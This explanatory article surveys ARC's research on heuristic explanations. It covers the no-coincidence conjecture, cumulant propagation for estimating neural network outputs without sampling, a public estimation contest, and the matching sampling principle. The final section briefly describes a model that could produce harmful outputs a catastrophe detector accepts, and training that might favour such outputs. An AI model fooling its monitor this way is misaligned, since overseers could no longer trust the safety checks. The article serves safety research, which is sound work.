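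ARC formulated its own version in 2023, and Neyman published it in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

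- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

We can estimate how surprising P is by treating a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits, which is a standard conjecture for deep enough circuits. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros then has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)), or e^(−2^n). For n = 20, that is about 10^(−455,000). Neyman suggests drawing circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates, which allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits at n = 20, so we should not expect any of them to have P by chance alone.

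Some circuits do have property P, such as one that flips every bit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string can convey to V, and most random circuits have no such structure.

V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks property P. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, only 2^n cases matter, and the chance of P rises to about 1/e, or 37 percent. V has to accept this structure as a possible reason for P, even though most circuits that have it lack P. If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Neyman, like most complexity theorists, thinks NP = coNP is false.

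ARC reached this version after several failures. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could recognise those without any advice by trying a few inputs. An earlier version, about graphs with far too many triangles, turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason, according to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

There is little evidence for the circuit version. Neyman reported that in ARC's experiments, randomly chosen small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. But a small circuit has little room for hidden structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. ARC still believes the conjecture mainly because of Gowers's intuition, and many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

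The conjecture may stay open for a long time. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that under a further assumption the 99 percent can be replaced with any figure below 100. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false, but points out that refuting it would also prove that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody can rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

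### Why ARC wants reasons

If the aim were only to get accurate numbers, sampling would often be enough. When a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument. But sampling gives the same answer even if someone has scrambled the circuit to hide how it works, so it can't reveal the structure responsible. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events, since telling a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) takes about 2^256 samples. ARC wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, and the network might never do it in any test.

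In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer illustrates the alternative with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion).

Sampling means picking m numbers at random, adding up their values of λ and dividing by m. This assumes that the other numbers resemble the chosen ones. A mechanistic estimate never makes this assumption. It starts by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated, which gives an estimate of 0. Examining the same m numbers then replaces only their own terms in the sum, so the total is divided by 2^30 instead of m. If a thousand values add up to 40, sampling gives 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004.

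If the presumption is right, the true average is typically of order 2^(−15), or 0.00003. A sample of a thousand has a typical error of 0.03, a thousand times as large, and it would take a sample of about a billion to do as well as guessing zero. If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible, but ARC claims that someone could then give a heuristic argument that would correct it.

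The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community blog certified in November 2026, settles part of this. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for any fixed ε above 0, the sum of λ up to x stays below x^(1/2 + ε) once x is large enough. So the full sum is about as small as independent signs would make it, although this gives no particular bound at 2^30. Contrary to Winer's post, the hypothesis does not imply that the values of λ are independent. The alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 has even smaller sums, though each term determines the next. The values of λ are in fact not independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). But the proof shows that no relation of this sort makes the sum large in the long run.

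### Three objections

As Winer acknowledges, nobody has defined "mechanistic". It can't just mean "deterministic", because a deterministic program can still sample, using points from a fixed, random-looking formula, and a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which parts of a system to examine. Christiano and colleagues explain the difference between deductive estimation and sampling by analogy with causes and effects. Deductive estimation works forwards from a circuit's definition to its behaviour, while sampling means observing the behaviour and inferring that something must be causing it. They use the distinction to choose examples and guide the search for algorithms, and accept that it is informal. The computational conjecture doesn't use the word "mechanistic", so it doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure. A proof of the conjecture might therefore not provide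 the kind of explanation ARC wants.

Another difficulty is that exhaustive checking seems to count as an explanation. Anyone can prove that a circuit with n input bits always outputs 1 by trying all 2^n inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a valid explanation but a bad one, and suggest scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the fact, minus the explanation's length. If each output is treated as a fair coin flip, the fact has probability 2^(−2^n), so with no explanation the score is −2^n in bits. An exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1 but is at least 2^n bits long, so its score is no better. A proof of a thousand bits would score −1000. They consider the exact formula unreasonable because length is a crude measure of how surprising an argument is, but they have no replacement. In the circuit conjecture, the requirement of polynomial length rules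 out exhaustive proofs. The problem remains for neural networks, since ARC expects an explanation of a language model to contain the facts the model has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", and so the explanation could be nearly as long as the model.

Christiano and colleagues think the best candidate for a true statement without a reason is the consistency of a strong system of axioms, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. Yet mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and if it is, Gödel's theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

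They sketch two possible reasons. One is that the axioms describe a process of building ever larger sets, which would yield a model of ZFC if it went on long enough. That depends on whether there is a set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists, and they have "no idea whatsoever" whether this is heuristically plausible. The other reason requires an estimator that counts the existence of a good argument as evidence. ZFC can prove that for every finite set of its axioms there is a proof that those axioms are consistent. From this, the estimator could conclude that each finite set is consistent, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, since any contradiction uses only finitely many axioms. A theorem of Martin Löb prevents a consistent proof system from proving that everything it proves is true, but the theorem does not obviously apply to estimates.

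Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to judge either argument, and would exclude consistency statements when testing their prediction. The exemption is awkward for a principle meant to cover all of mathematics, but it matters less for circuits. If a circuit had property P only because ZFC is consistent, V would not have to confirm that ZFC is consistent. It could accept advice that the circuit searches for contradictions in ZFC, since hardly any random circuit does that.

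## Estimating what a neural network does without sampling it

Once the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, it hopes to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, even if that means one input in 10^18. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how a model's structure could reveal so low a rate. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, checks each of the model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the alarm rate is (10^(−6))^3 = 10^(−18). Finding this rate by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three rates separately takes a few million.

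This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual inputs satisfied all three, the alarm rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore has to account for anything that different parts of a model have in common.

### From a small circuit to a network

One example is a circuit with three input bits x, y and z, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Part A outputs 1 if x is 1 and at least one of y and z is 1. Part B outputs 1 if y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. The whole circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B does.

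A and B each output 1 with probability 3/8. If we treat them as independent, the chance that exactly one outputs 1 is 2 · 3/8 · 5/8 = 30/64. Checking all eight possible inputs shows that the actual chance is 2/8. The estimate is too high because A and B use the same inputs and so usually agree. Both output 1 with probability 2/8, where independence would give 9/64, so their covariance is 7/64. Subtracting this once from the chance that only A outputs 1, and once from the chance that only B does, lowers the estimate to 16/64, the correct 2/8.

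Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this kind of correction to long calculations. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones, which are all zero for a Gaussian, measure how far the distribution is from one. The method works out the cumulants after each step from those before it.

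ARC has applied it mainly to multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common type of neural network. Each hidden layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, applies an activation function to each result, and passes the new list to the next layer. The number n is the network's width, and the number of hidden layers is its depth. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

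At the start, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. We can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix W changes them. The list of means is multiplied by W, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on. After the first multiplication, each number is still exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance σ² equal to the sum of the squared weights in its row of W.

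The algorithm next applies the activation function, ReLU, which replaces z with max(z, 0). If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is the integral of z · e^(−z²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) from 0 to infinity, which equals σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. The average squared output is σ²/2, because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero. The variance is therefore σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), or about 0.34σ². For two units whose inputs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and covariance c, the covariance of the outputs is a series that begins c/4 + c²/(4πσ₁σ₂). In a wide random network, c is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms are small enough for the algorithm to drop.

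The larger approximation comes at the second layer. Each number there is a weighted sum of n ReLU outputs, none of which is Gaussian. For large n the sum is close to Gaussian, but the exact mean after the next ReLU also depends on third-order and higher cumulants. There are about n^K cumulants of order K, so no program can track them all. The algorithm picks a maximum order K and sets all higher-order cumulants to zero. This is another form of the presumption of independence, because it assumes the numbers have no relations beyond those tracked. The algorithm repeats these steps through the network and returns the final means.

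### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues analysed the method for networks with random Gaussian weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights. They then average the error over many networks.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is of order n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation takes about the same number. A version that stores the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form needs about n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of n.

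The proof applies to networks of fixed depth as the width grows, and only to polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to other activation functions with more work. The n-fold saving also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to reach that accuracy, or 65,000 at width 256. ε must also shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

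The obvious algorithm also has a flaw, which is that it drops the later terms of the series even where a unit is paired with itself. The covariance between two different units is small in a wide network, but a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is not small, so dropping the later terms there leaves an error that does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

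They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in places by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. With 8, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. Minor operations take up most of the running time in ARC's current code, so the advantage in seconds may differ.

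Rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. In 2024, Wilson Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability that a small language model produces a particular rare output. Importance sampling worked best. It searches for inputs that lead to the output, then corrects for the bias this introduces. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did less well but still beat plain sampling.

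For random networks, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a number in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling that many times is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million. Even 2 in 100 million is ten orders of magnitude above 10^(−18), and a number exceeding 3 is a far simpler event than a catastrophe.

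Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by reducing the estimated average error, without running either network on sample inputs. The method worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates became less reliable as training made the smaller network less random.

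### A public contest on deeper networks

The method works less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers its squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. In mid-2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to find better algorithms for the same task, with any method allowed. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

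AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first main phase, which used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveys the published entries. In its first version, the gain from tracking third-order cumulants falls from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. One team found a low-compute substitute for fourth-order cumulants that cut the third-order method's error by 77 percent, but the result was still about eight times worse than a good set of evenly spread sample points.

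For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo (September 2026), describes an entry then in about tenth place on the public leaderboard. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget. The entry reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget and added an approximation for fourth-order cumulants. On the contest's score, which multiplies the squared error by the share of the budget used, it was about 200 times better than sampling. The AI model Claude wrote all the code under the contestant's direction. These are leaderboard figures, but AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning the entries on new networks.

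The results of both phases fit the conjectured error bound. The ratio of depth to width was 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second. Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling on networks with the second ratio, which had 4 hidden layers and width 256. No mechanistic method won on the narrow, deep networks of the first phase, despite prizes and many entries. This doesn't rule out a method that could, but ARC has no proof that one exists.

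### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is that estimates derived from structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a type of network or other program with parameters θ, and let M_θ(c, x) be its output for a context c and a random input x. For instance, c could be the opening of a prompt and x the rest. The matching sampling principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

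- G runs in time at most a constant times Time(M_θ)/ε², about the time needed for 1/ε² samples.
- For a random context c, the expected squared error of G's estimate of the average output over x is at most ε² times the expected variance of M_θ(c, x) over x. This is the error that 1/ε² samples would give.
- G is mechanistic.

The context is there to rule out a trivial solution. If the only question were the average output of M_θ, the explanation could contain the answer. A random context usually makes the possible answers far too numerous to list, so the explanation has to describe the network in a way that helps estimate the output for most contexts.

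ARC defends the principle by considering how a mechanistic estimate could do worse than sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, where a simple heuristic predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. By the no-coincidence principle, a difference this large must have a reason. Perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to specify those ten bits, because the estimator can try the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512, it counts how many of them give 1 and assumes that half of the rest do. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks,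 which have more structure to exploit.

Wu and colleagues point out that the principle implies one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that follows the training from the same seed, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces a suitable π. The error bound then holds on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

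Since "mechanistic" has no formal definition, nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole. ARC hoped to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture. The squared error of sampling after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the squared errors for every N gives an infinite total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum of its squared errors finite. Researchers and AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this property without judging what counts as mechanistic.

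An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in Lean. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues conclude in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that the stronger conjecture is very likely false. The counterexample refutes only a version of it that counts how often an estimator reads random data, and a full disproof may need an assumption from complexity theory. The property was an imperfect substitute anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often has it without being mechanistic.

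ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers that a strategic mistake, partly because AI systems would probably soon be able to settle such a formal problem. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not contradict. That seems fair mathematically, but the counterexample leaves ARC's central conjecture without an exact form that others could test in the same way.

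### From random networks to safe ones

Random weights are the easiest case because training gives a network its abilities, including any dangerous ones. ARC plans to start from a method for random networks and adapt it at each step of training. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, selected to make the network perform well, plus a random part.

ARC has tried this on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation may fail even here, because selected weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC's alternative is to approximate the network by a polynomial and record combinations of its coefficients during training. These records serve as the explanation, and the cumulants of the output are infinite sums built from them. In November 2025, ARC could approximate the sums by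 brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but was still looking for a method for less extreme cases.

In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to convey structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that explanations should be compressed descriptions of how the network came about. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine its weights, but recovering the weights from this short description means repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore also include longer descriptions that take less time to run.

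Structure can also be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could find an explanation by studying them. ARC proposes to watch training and record each structure as it forms. This requires the full training record, so it doesn't help someone who receives only the finished weights. It also assumes that the explaining algorithm can recognise structure as it forms, a problem ARC has yet to solve in a simple case.

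The inputs raise a different problem, since no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that one must learn the input distribution from data. He argues that sampling is safe here because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training might produce a model that fools us. If inputs came from a Gaussian with an unknown mean, for example, one could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. This can be more accurate than running the model on the same samples. Rare events are harder because the estimate depends on the far tails of the assumed distribution. One can learn almost nothing from a million recorded conversations about requests that occur once in 10^18. ARC had spent very little time on such questions by June 2026.

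Even if the alarm rate is estimated accurately, a model smarter than the catastrophe detector might produce harmful outputs that the detector accepts, and training to lower the alarm rate could then favour such outputs. ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would use an explanation of why a model normally performs well to flag cases where its output looks good for a different reason. But Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot "even begin to articulate" how it would work. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.
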